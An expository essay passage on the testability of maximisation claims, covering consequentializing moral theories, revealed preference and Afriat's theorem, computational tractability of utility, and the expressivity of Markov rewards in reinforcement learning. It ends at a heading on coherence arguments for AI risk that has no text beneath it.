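Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if it has the best outcome available. Critics object that a judge shouldn't convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, even if the riot would be worse. A consequentialist can reply that the wrongful conviction is itself part of the outcome, and is bad enough to outweigh the riot. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes a general recipe from Dreier (1993), which is to take whatever features of an act matter under a moral theory and build them into the consequences. If the recipe always works, every moral theory is a form of consequentialism, and calling a theory consequentialist doesn't distinguish it from any other.

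Brown argues that some moral theories can't be represented as consequentialist. In Brown's model, each option is an entire possible world, and a moral theory specifies which options are right for each person on each menu. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of worlds, the same for everyone, such that the right options on any menu are always the highest-ranked ones. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist if and only if it meets three conditions, and finds familiar theories that violate each of them.

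The first condition is that the same options are right for everyone who faces the same choice. Many people believe that you shouldn't kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. On this view, if the choice is between a world where I violate someone's rights and one where you do, I should choose the second and you should choose the first, so no single ranking of the two worlds can be right for both of us.

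Brown also requires every menu to contain at least one right option. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights breaks this condition if people sometimes can't avoid violating someone's rights.

The remaining condition, dominance, requires that if one option is right and another wrong on some menu, the second is wrong on every menu that includes the first. Brown's counterexample is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, so both are right.

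A circular morality can also leave no right option. Suppose A is right and B wrong when they are the only options, and the same holds for B over C and for C over A. By dominance, all three are wrong when all three are available.

One way to accommodate the rule against killing is to give each person their own ranking, in which their own violations are especially bad. Brown replies that many sets of rankings would then fit equally well, because nothing determines how my outcomes compare with yours, so there would be no single good for everyone to maximise. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, disagrees with Brown about the limits of consequentialism and defends a version in which value is the same for everyone but each person still faces constraints on what they themselves may do.

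Brown's limits also depend on how we distinguish one world from another. The model lets any person face any set of worlds. Brown concedes that if we allowed only realistic choices, you and I might never face the same worlds, so the condition that the same options are right for both of us would rule nothing out. The dominance condition is also vulnerable, because a complete description of a world could include the options that someone turned down. Producing 80 when 120 was possible would then be a different outcome from producing 80 when the maximum was 100, and the 80% theory would no longer violate dominance.

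## A shopper whose purchases can refute utility maximisation

Economists look for circular preferences in shopping records. They describe each basket only by the quantities of goods in it, so two baskets with the same contents are the same outcome, whatever else was available. Prices and spending determine which other baskets the shopper could have bought instead. With these descriptions fixed in advance, two purchases can show that a shopper isn't maximising any utility function on which more is better.

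Paul Samuelson introduced this approach, called *revealed preference*, in 1938. If you buy one basket when you could have afforded another, you reveal that you like the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, you reveal that you like the first more, because you could have bought the other and spent the change on something extra.

### Two shoppers

Suppose an apple costs £2 and a banana £1 on Monday, and the prices are swapped on Tuesday. (4, 1) means four apples and one banana.

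The first shopper buys (4, 1) on Monday and (1, 4) on Tuesday, spending £9 each day. On Monday, (1, 4) would have cost £6. For £9 the shopper could have bought (1, 7), which is (1, 4) with three more bananas, so (4, 1) must have a higher utility than (1, 4). On Tuesday, (4, 1) would have cost £6, so (1, 4) must have a higher utility than (4, 1). No utility function can satisfy both conditions.

The second shopper buys (1, 7) on Monday and (7, 1) on Tuesday, also for £9 each. On each day the other basket would have cost £15, so the shopper could not have bought it for £9. The purchases therefore don't show which basket the shopper prefers, and they don't contradict utility maximisation.

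### Afriat's theorem

With more purchases, a contradiction can run through a longer chain. Let $x^t$ be the basket bought at prices $p^t$, and let $p\cdot x$ be the cost of basket $x$ at prices $p$. Write $x^t\,R\,x^s$ if $p^t\cdot x^t\ge p^t\cdot x^s$, meaning that the shopper could have afforded $x^s$ when they bought $x^t$. Write $x^t\,P\,x^s$ if $x^s$ was strictly cheaper. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* requires that there is no chain with

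$$x^{1}\,R\,x^{2}\,R\,\dots\,R\,x^{K}\quad\text{and}\quad x^{K}\,P\,x^{1}.$$

*Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) outlines how economists arrived at this condition. Samuelson's original axiom compared baskets only in pairs, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950. Sydney Afriat proved the main theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian introduced the generalised axiom and a practical way to check it in 1982. A computer lists the direct comparisons, follows the chains to find the indirect ones, and then looks for any basket A that ranks above a basket B even though the shopper bought B when A was cheaper.

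Afriat's theorem says that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase optimal. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof. If there are no forbidden chains, we can find a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

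$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t).$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of basket $x^t$, and $\lambda^t$ is roughly the value of an extra pound at the time. The proof assigns these numbers level by level, starting with the baskets that no other basket ranks above. At each level it makes $u^t$ low enough and $\lambda^t$ high enough to satisfy the inequalities. The utility function is then

$$U(x)=\min_t\{u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\}.$$

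Every other basket the shopper could have afforded cost no more than $x^t$, so its utility is at most $u^t$. The inequalities guarantee that $x^t$ has utility $u^t$, so it was an optimal purchase.

For the second shopper, we can set both $u$'s to 9 and both $\lambda$'s to 1. With $a$ apples and $b$ bananas, this gives

$$U(a,b)=\min(2a+b,\ a+2b).$$

Both baskets have a utility of 9, and no basket affordable on either day has a higher utility. For the first shopper, the inequalities require $u^2\le u^1-3\lambda^1$ and $u^1\le u^2-3\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0\le-3(\lambda^1+\lambda^2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$'s are positive.

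The second shopper's utility function represents their purchases, but not strictly, because (3, 3) would also have had a utility of 9 on Monday. A stronger axiom forbids chains of different baskets even if every comparison in them is weak. If purchases satisfy it, they can be represented by a utility function with a single best basket for every budget. The second shopper's purchases do satisfy it, so they also have a strict representation.

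The theorem can also predict purchases, as Crawford and De Rock explain. Suppose a shopper has bought (4, 1) on Monday and has £9 to spend on Tuesday. Spending all £9 on a basket with three or fewer apples would violate the axiom, because the shopper could have afforded that basket on Monday, and Monday's basket costs less than £9 on Tuesday. This excludes a third of the ways to spend the money. If the shopper had bought (1, 7) on Monday, the axiom would exclude nothing on Tuesday.

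### What the test holds fixed

Without the requirement that more is better, a constant utility function would fit any list of purchases, as it fits any policy. Requiring the function to be concave doesn't rule out any additional lists. If a list fits some utility function under which a small change can always improve a basket, it also fits a concave one.

The goods must also be divisible, or the shopper must have something else to spend the change on. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an item for £3 when a different item costs £2, then buys the other item when the prices swap. This violates the axiom. But if the shopper cares only about the number of items, can buy only whole ones, and has no use for the £1 of change, both purchases are optimal. If the shopper could spend the change on a divisible good they want, paying the extra pound would be a mistake.

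The most important assumption is that the same basket has the same utility on both days. If we treat Monday's apples and Tuesday's apples as different goods, the first shopper's contradiction disappears. Suppose the utility of a basket is $a^8b$ on Monday and $ab^8$ on Tuesday. Maximising $a^8b$ means spending eight-ninths of the money on apples, so (4, 1) is the only best basket on Monday. By the same reasoning, (1, 4) is the only best basket on Tuesday. Distinguishing goods by date removes every possible violation, just as splitting options by menu did for the circular chooser.

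Other changes to the description have the same effect. Bilancini (2010), in *On the Rationalizability of Observed Consumers' Choices*, proves that preferences can fit any finite list of purchases if they can depend on the set of affordable baskets. If they can instead depend on what other people buy, refutation is possible in principle, but Bilancini finds that it almost never is in practice, because we can compare two purchases only if everyone else bought the same things both times.

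### How demanding the test is

Even with undated goods, some budgets can't produce a violation. Suppose the shopper has £9 on Monday and £20 on Tuesday, with the same prices as before. Any basket that costs £20 on Tuesday would have cost at least £10 on Monday, so the shopper couldn't have bought it then. Tuesday's purchase may reveal a preference over Monday's, but never the reverse. If no two of a household's budget lines cross, its purchases satisfy the axiom whatever it buys. This problem is common in real data because incomes often rise by more than relative prices change.

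In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how demanding a test is by calculating how often a random shopper would fail it. Suppose a shopper has £9 on both days and picks a random point on each budget line. The shopper fails the test only if Monday's basket is affordable on Tuesday and Tuesday's is affordable on Monday. Each has a probability of 1/3, so only one random shopper in nine fails.

Afriat's *efficiency index* measures how serious a violation is. It is the largest fraction $e$ for which the contradictions disappear if we compare each purchase only with baskets that cost at most $e$ times as much. The first shopper spent £9 each day when the other basket would have cost £6, so their index is 2/3. This can be read as meaning that they might have wasted up to a third of their money. Purchases that satisfy the axiom have an index of 1.

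These two measures can conflict. If the more expensive fruit costs only 10% more than the other, instead of twice as much, the share of random shoppers who fail rises from 11% to 23%. But none of them can have an index below 0.91, because no mistake wastes much money when the prices are so similar.

Reinhard Selten's 1991 measure of predictive success, $m=r-a$, adjusts the pass rate for the difficulty of the test. Here $r$ is the proportion of real shoppers who pass and $a$ is the proportion of all possible purchases that would pass. If a theory allows every possible purchase, every shopper passes and the theory scores $1-1=0$.

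| Two days of shopping | Random shoppers who fail | Lowest possible efficiency index | Selten's $m$ if every real shopper passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9 each day, one fruit twice the price of the other | 11% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Equal spending, one fruit 10% dearer than the other | 23% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Budgets that never cross | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Dated goods | 0% | 1 | 0 |

If only 85% of shoppers passed the first test, $m$ would be about $-0.04$, which means that shoppers would pass less often than if they chose at random. These figures depend on how we define random choice. Picking any point on the budget line with equal probability isn't very realistic, and a different definition would give a different $a$.

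In *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) used Selten's measure to distinguish a success for economic theory from a test that almost any behaviour would pass. They applied it to a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that accounting for the test's difficulty can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

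### An experiment in the Netherlands

Experimenters can avoid undemanding budgets by choosing the budgets themselves. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2011), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 problems, participants divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had a 50% chance. A token in one account usually cost more than a token in the other, and the budget lines varied at random. The 25 lines form 300 pairs, many of which cross, so someone choosing at random would have many opportunities to contradict themselves.

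The average efficiency index was about 0.88. Participants with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger people. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for current income, education and family structure. Adding controls for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results made little difference.

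This is some evidence that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory, although the correlation doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer. A high index also doesn't prove that someone decides well. A participant who always put everything in the first account would have an index of 1, since every choice would maximise that account's payout. But whenever the second account was cheaper, they could have had the same chance of a larger payout by choosing it instead.

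### Is "everyone maximises something" testable?

The first shopper's purchases refute a specific hypothesis, which includes assumptions about what counts as a basket and the assumption that more is better. Economists have also argued about whether anything could refute the bare claim that everyone maximises something.

Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that nothing could refute the claim that every decision-maker maximises something. We can't verify the claim, because we can't check everyone. And if someone doesn't seem to maximise one thing, they may be maximising another, and we could never finish checking the infinitely many candidates. Bruce Caldwell agreed in 1983 that the claim can't be refuted, but for different reasons. He argued that it doesn't say what people maximise, so calling that thing "glitch" would make the claim no more testable. He also argued that we can blame any failed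 test on a change in the person's preferences or information.

Philippe Mongin replied to Boland in 1986 that claims of this form can be testable, and used utility theory as his example. Revealed preference theory replaces "there is a utility function that fits these purchases" with a condition on the purchases themselves. A single forbidden chain rules out every increasing utility function, so we don't need to reject infinitely many of them one at a time.

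Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, also reject Boland's argument. Suppose someone claims that everyone is exposed in infancy to some air pollutant that makes them completely bald by 25. This claim has the same form as Boland's, but one 30-year-old with hair would refute it. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik reject Caldwell's "glitch" argument too, because we can test whether choices are consistent with a ranking without knowing what the ranking is about.

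But they conclude that we can neither verify nor falsify the claim, because an observer can't know how the person distinguishes between options. In their example, a diner chooses beef stew over rice salad on some days and the reverse on others. No ranking fits these choices until the observer distinguishes cold days from hot ones. An observer who finds a violation has therefore shown only that either the person doesn't maximise utility or the observer described the options wrongly, and there are infinitely many other descriptions to try.

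Mongin is right if we fix the description first; otherwise, Dasgupta and colleagues are right. They acknowledge that their difficulty arises throughout science, since every test of a hypothesis also tests some background assumptions.

Dasgupta and colleagues also show that maximising doesn't always produce consistent choices between actions. In one of their games, a player picks $a$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are available, but $c$ when only $a$ and $c$ are. The player wants to maximise its payoff both times. Removing $b$ changes what the opponent expects, and therefore what it does, so the same action leads to a different outcome.

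We can't always replace "there is a utility function" with a quick check on the data either. Galambos (2019), in *Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory*, asks whether some set of preferences would make the observed choices of players in a game a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own action. Checking this is NP-complete, so it is as hard as many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

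### Utility functions that are easy to maximise

Real shoppers have limited time to think. Someone deciding which of 50 items to buy has $2^{50}$ possible baskets, about a quadrillion, and for some utility functions no shortcut is known for finding the best one. We might therefore expect a theory that allows only utility functions that are easy to maximise to exclude more behaviour.

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, prove that if any utility function fits a shopper's purchases, so does one that a computer can maximise in strongly polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem). Requiring that the utility function be quick to maximise therefore rules out no further patterns of consumer choice. For divisible goods, Afriat's construction suggests why. His utility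 function is the smallest of a finite number of linear functions, and finding its maximum within a budget is a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

The observer chooses the easy utility function after seeing the purchases. The shopper might have a different utility function that is hard to maximise, and the two functions could imply different purchases on budgets that the observer hasn't seen. The theorem therefore shows only that no finite list of purchases could reveal an effect of limits on computation, and such limits may still affect shoppers.

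Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, reaches the opposite result for choices under risk. The chooser makes many decisions at once, such as how much to invest in each of dozens of assets, and needs a single method that works for every menu of a certain kind, however long. The method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the menu's description. Under standard conjectures in computer science, such as P ≠ NP, most expected utility functions cannot be maximised by any tractable method.

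If utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision, 50 decisions with two options each require only 50 comparisons. But utility might instead be the largest of the 50 payoffs. For example, a logic puzzle might have 50 statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "statement 3 is true or statement 8 is false". Suppose each condition corresponds to a different, equally likely state of the world, and an answer of "true" or "false" for a statement pays 1 in that state if it satisfies the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utility of a set of answers is then the proportion of conditions they satisfy. Anyone who could always maximise expected utility quickly could also quickly find the answers that satisfy the most conditions, which is a famously hard problem.

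Camara proves that if the decisions are interchangeable, a tractable expected utility maximiser must have a utility function that is a sum of separate terms. Such an agent makes each decision without considering the others, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. An investor who cares only about total income must then be indifferent to risk, valuing £100 for certain the same as a 50% chance of £200. If the decisions aren't interchangeable, some links between them are possible. For example, someone could decide which coat and sunscreen to buy for each place they might live, and then choose where to live.

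The two results differ because Echenique, Golovin and Wierman need a utility function that fits a finite list of past purchases, while Camara requires one utility function to be manageable on every menu, including menus nobody has offered yet. Camara's requirement restricts the function itself.

People often make related decisions separately. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested this in experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping. Between 40% and 43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and at most 15% made choices consistent with considering all their decisions together. After adjusting for how precisely each theory predicts behaviour, as Selten's measure does, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 73% of participants. This fits Camara's prediction, but people may bracket their choices for other reasons,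 such as not noticing that the decisions are related.

Bracketing can also lead to very bad choices. In a simplified version of one of Camara's examples, someone runs 98 projects and needs at least one to succeed. There are 100 equally likely states of the world. Each project has a safe-looking version that succeeds in states 99 and 100, and another version that succeeds in only one state, which is different for each project and numbered from 1 to 98. Considered separately, the safe-looking version is always better, with a 2% chance of success instead of 1%. But choosing it for every project gives only a 2% chance that any project succeeds, while choosing the other version every time gives a 98% chance.

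Camara proves that, for many goals, no tractable chooser that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result. Tractable methods that violate the axioms can sometimes guarantee a substantial fraction, such as half. A chooser using such a method would fail a test for expected utility maximisation, even though its choices serve the goal better than any it could make while satisfying the axioms.

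## Tasks that no reward on states and actions can express

Camara's tractable chooser needed a utility function that is a sum of separate terms. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a sum from the start, because the agent maximises the expected total of its Markov rewards. Here, each reward may depend on the current state, the current action and sometimes the next state. Some utility functions on whole histories can't be written as a total of such rewards, so this assumption excludes some goals.

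The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical signal. Whether this is true, or even informative, depends largely on what is allowed to determine the signal.

### A return ticket

Suppose a commuter travels to work in the morning and home in the evening, each time by bus (action 1) or train (action 2). A return ticket is valid on only one of them, so the acceptable policies are those that use the same transport both ways. The state records only whether it is morning or evening. If $V_{12}$ is the value of taking the bus out and the train back, and so on, then

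$$V_{ij}=r(\text{morning},i)+\gamma\,r(\text{evening},j),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. It follows that

$$V_{11}+V_{22}=V_{12}+V_{21},$$

because each side contains the same four rewards. If both acceptable policies were better than both of the others, the left side would be larger. No Markov reward can therefore express this task. A reward on histories can, by paying 1 in the evening if the commuter uses the same transport as in the morning. The acceptable policies then earn $\gamma$ and the others earn nothing.

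In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding result for an agent that must take a different action in each of two states. Their proof also covers environments where the values can't simply be added because actions affect which state comes next. Any policy that isn't optimal can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering its value at any step. Changing one of the commuter's journeys always makes an acceptable policy unacceptable. If both acceptable policies are better than the rest, any such change lowers the value, so both must already be optimal. But then both actions are optimal in both states, so the unacceptable policies are optimal too, which contradicts the assumption that they are worse.

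The commuter's four policies have 15 non-empty subsets and can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. A designer might want every policy in a subset to be better than every policy outside it, and might also want the policies in the subset to be equally good.

| What the reward may depend on | Single policies (of 4) | Sets, with members equally good (of 15) | Sets, with members allowed to differ (of 15) | Rankings (of 24) |
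|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| The whole history | 4 | 15 | 15 | 24 |

The 9 comes from allowing the bus, the train or both on each journey. If the members of a set may differ in value, only "same transport" and "different transport" remain impossible to express. In a ranking, the worst policy has to differ from the best on both journeys, so only 8 rankings can be expressed.

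### A single policy excludes nothing

The first column of the table holds in general. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the state, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) defines a reward of $+1$ when the action matches the policy and $-1$ when it doesn't. This is nearly the same as the reward Armstrong and Mindermann gave their greedy planner. So if we observe one agent that always does the same thing in the same state, the hypothesis that it maximises some Markov reward rules out nothing.

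Abel and colleagues describe a single policy that no reward can make better than every other policy, but only because one other policy behaves identically, differing only in a state that neither ever reaches.

The hypothesis excludes agents that act differently in the same state, unless we allow ties. If the state is just "lunchtime", no Markov reward strictly represents someone who alternates between peanut butter and jam. A utility function on options and menus failed for the same reason.

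Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can describe it by listing the allowed actions in each state. The task "always go in the same direction" does not meet this condition, because whether an action is allowed in one state depends on what the agent does in other states.

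This condition is very restrictive. With four states and three actions there are $3^4=81$ deterministic policies, which form about $2.4\times10^{24}$ non-empty sets. There are seven ways to choose the allowed actions in each state, so if every policy visits every state, only $7^4=2{,}401$ of these sets meet the condition.

### Finding a reward, or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues consider a designer who wants a learning agent to carry out a task. The designer can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of some fixed length. A ranking of trajectories can express instructions such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty. For each kind of specification, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

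They also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. The policy's value is found by multiplying each of these numbers by the corresponding reward and adding the results. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

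For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm need only compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state. It runs in polynomial time. If the rewards can take only a few values, such as 0 and 1, satisfying a partial ranking becomes NP-hard.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by running the algorithm on small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and was higher when they could differ in value. These trends may depend on the environments chosen, but the results show that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to specially constructed examples.

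Alice may also not know which environment Bob will face. Abel and colleagues describe a task that a reward can express in either of two environments, but that no single reward can express in both. Bob must take action 1 in one state and action 2 in another. In the first environment this keeps him in the first state, and in the second it keeps him in the second state. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favour each state over the other. The problem disappears in this example if the reward can depend on actions, since Alice can then reward the correct action in each state.

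### Five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ on histories, and we can define the reward for each step as the change in $u$ at that step. The reward hypothesis is then trivially true, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

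To obtain a Markov reward, the paper adds an axiom about time, *temporal γ-indifference*. Together with the other four, it is equivalent to

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ added at the beginning, and the discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 but may vary from step to step. Adding the same first step to two histories therefore multiplies the difference between their utilities by $\gamma(t)$. It can weaken a preference or remove it, but never reverse it.

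The commuter's task requires the bus home to be better than the train after a morning on the bus, and worse after a morning on the train. But with a reward on states and actions, if the bus home is better on its own, it is better after either morning trip.

| Axiom | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Pursue both justice and mercy, with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A |
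| Independence | Make as much profit as possible while keeping the risk of an accident at or below 1% |
| Continuity | Avoid any risk of an accident, however small, before considering profit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Use the same transport both ways |

The 1% limit violates independence. Suppose a taxi firm can choose a plan with a profit of 10 and a 2% risk, or one with a profit of 5 and no risk. The first breaks the limit, so the firm prefers the second. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm carries out its chosen plan or closes for the day, with no profit and no risk. The first plan now has an expected profit of 5 and a 1% risk, which the limit allows, while the second has an expected profit of 2.5. The firm now prefers the first plan, although the coin toss mixed both plans with the same alternative.

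A firm that gives safety absolute priority violates continuity. It prefers a profit of 10 without an accident to a profit of 5 without one, and it prefers both to an accident. Continuity requires the firm to prefer some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to the middle one, but it rejects every gamble that could end in an accident.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must give up goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. It advises designers to learn what the five axioms require before they specify a reward. The taxi firm's 1% limit looks like an ordinary safety rule, even though defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a goal which violates the axioms is irrational.

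*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also distinguishes people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them. On this view, experiments in which people violate the axioms don't refute the hypothesis, since people may have coherent goals and pursue them badly. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an observer would first have to separate goals from errors.

### Risk, competing objectives and keeping options open

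Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to have the right optimal policy, because a learning algorithm in a complicated environment will often produce a policy that isn't optimal. They prove that, by this standard, a single Markov reward can combine several others only as a weighted sum.

Suppose an agent can earn one unit of A or one unit of B at each step, and we judge it by whichever expected total is smaller. Always choosing the same one scores zero, but tossing a coin each time scores higher. Under a single Markov reward, tossing a coin between two actions can never be better than both actions.

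Risk aversion causes a different problem. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually represent this by applying a curve to the total, such as a square root, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. With a square root, the first unit adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41. But apart from discounting, a Markov reward must be the same each time the agent takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals differ only in zero point and scale. Changing the reward therefore cannot express any standard risk-averse utility function.

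The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. If each route through the environment ends in its own final state, a designer can adjust the reward there to make the total any function of the original total. But the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the same reward may lead to different behaviour in another environment.

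*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an example where caution makes the best action depend on the past. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. It maximises the average total minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. For any $\lambda$ above 2, the second policy is better, and no Markov reward can strictly represent it unless the state records the first number.

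The paper attributes this to a violation of the axiom about time, a violation that a larger state can repair. Enlarging the state recovers the best policy, but the goal also violates independence. With $\lambda=3$, the agent prefers getting 1 for certain to getting 0 for certain, yet prefers getting 0 for certain to an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores $0.5-0.75=-0.25$. Even a utility function on whole histories can't reproduce those preferences.

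Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what the agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". The agent can obey this instruction without ever returning. In any known environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and penalise the others. But the list changes with the environment, so no single ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

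### Comparing ways to specify a goal

Markov reward is one of many ways to specify a goal. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 of them and determine, for each pair, whether either can express every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only policies whose choice of action depends on the current state alone, though that choice may be random.

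Several practical methods differ in what they can express. Long-run average reward can distinguish an agent that never leaves a safe place from one that at each step has some chance, however small, of leaving forever. Under discounted reward, the difference in value shrinks towards zero as that chance does. But average reward is unaffected by anything that matters only in the first thousand steps, which discounted reward can reflect. Temporal logic describes a goal by a formula that is either true or false of the whole trajectory, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.

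Even an unrestricted choice of utility function on histories can't express some rankings of random policies. Suppose we want a policy to succeed at least half the time, and don't care how much more often it succeeds. The utility function has to give success a higher utility than failure, but then a 90% chance of success has a higher expected utility than a 50% chance.

Several rewards can express more tasks than one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that multidimensional Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For our commuter, ignoring discounting, suppose one reward is 1 for a morning bus and $-1$ for an evening bus, and a second reward has the opposite signs. Among deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones keep both totals at or above zero. But if policies can be random, a commuter who tosses a coin before each journey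 also meets this requirement, because both totals average zero, even though half of the return tickets will be useless.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence, and the ranking of policies it produces to the sentence's meaning. Different rewards can produce the same ranking, and some goal languages can express more than others. Their survey lists average, constrained and lexicographic rewards as more expressive than Markov rewards. But Markov rewards are easy to compute with, because an algorithm can calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow it.

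### Rewards that an experiment could check

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, restricts rewards in another way. The agent doesn't perceive its reward directly, but at any moment it could estimate the reward by an experiment, which may have downsides. For example, a gardening robot's reward might depend on the health of a plant's roots, which it can inspect only by digging the plant up. Kosoy calls such a reward function an *instrumental reward function*, gives two equivalent definitions, and proves a bound on how much an agent loses by having to learn.

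An instrumental reward function depends on what experiments could reveal about the current situation, not on past observations. If an experiment can estimate the reward, two situations that no experiment could distinguish must have the same reward. Suppose the return half of the commuter's ticket is collected when it is used. After the evening journey, an unused half in the commuter's pocket would show that the two journeys didn't match, so a reward could depend on it. If the morning journey left no trace, no instrumental reward could depend on whether the journeys matched. The indicator utility is therefore not an instrumental reward when it depends on a past action that left no trace.

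The restriction therefore excludes more tasks in some environments than in others. If a camera records every action and keeps the film, an experiment could recover the whole history from it, so a reward could again depend on all of that history.

### Adding memory to the state

A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that the commuter's state was badly described. Someone travelling home with a bus ticket is in a different situation from someone with a train ticket. If the state includes the ticket, a Markov reward function can give a reward of 1 for using it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows this kind of fix, because a designer who sets the rewards may observe more than the agent does.

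A *reward machine* adds the memory systematically. It has a finite number of internal states, which change in response to events, and the rewards depend on those changes. For the commuter, its states only need to record "bus" or "train". As *RM-VLM* (2026) explains, a reward that depends on history when we consider only the state of the world becomes Markov when we include the state of the machine. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), this lets designers use standard learning algorithms that would otherwise not apply.

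Each addition to the state also removes some of the hypothesis's content. Take the three-step agent again, and let a fair coin toss determine each observation:

| What the state records | Number of states | Policies with a strict representation (of 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| The latest observation, if any | 3 | 8 |
| The latest observation and the round | 5 | 32 |
| All observations so far | 7 | 128 |

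In the last row, a Markov reward can assign reward to whatever the agent does at each of its seven decision points. This is the step-by-step version of the indicator utility, and it can represent any deterministic policy.

A fixed reward machine still can't express some tasks if the number of rounds is unlimited. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that ordinary reward machines can recognise only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory. If there is no limit on the number of crates, for example, they can't check that a robot has returned exactly as many as it took. The paper proposes a more powerful machine that can count. But over a fixed number of rounds, a large enough ordinary machine can store the entire history, so an observer who chooses the machine after seeing the behaviour can always find one that fits.

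Engineers have a practical reason to keep the state small: an agent learns little about situations it rarely meets. The three-step agent has 64 possible histories, but it would have over a million if it acted for ten steps. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to study Markov rewards instead of rewards on histories.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup argue in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that constructing the state may be a substantial part of intelligent behaviour, and that reward maximisation then needs another principle alongside it. For example, a commuter who remembers the morning's ticket has constructed part of the state before any reward is calculated. To test the reward hypothesis on the commuter, an observer would need independent evidence of what the commuter remembers, such as whether hiding the ticket changes the journey home.

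## A twitching robot and the argument from coherence to AI risk

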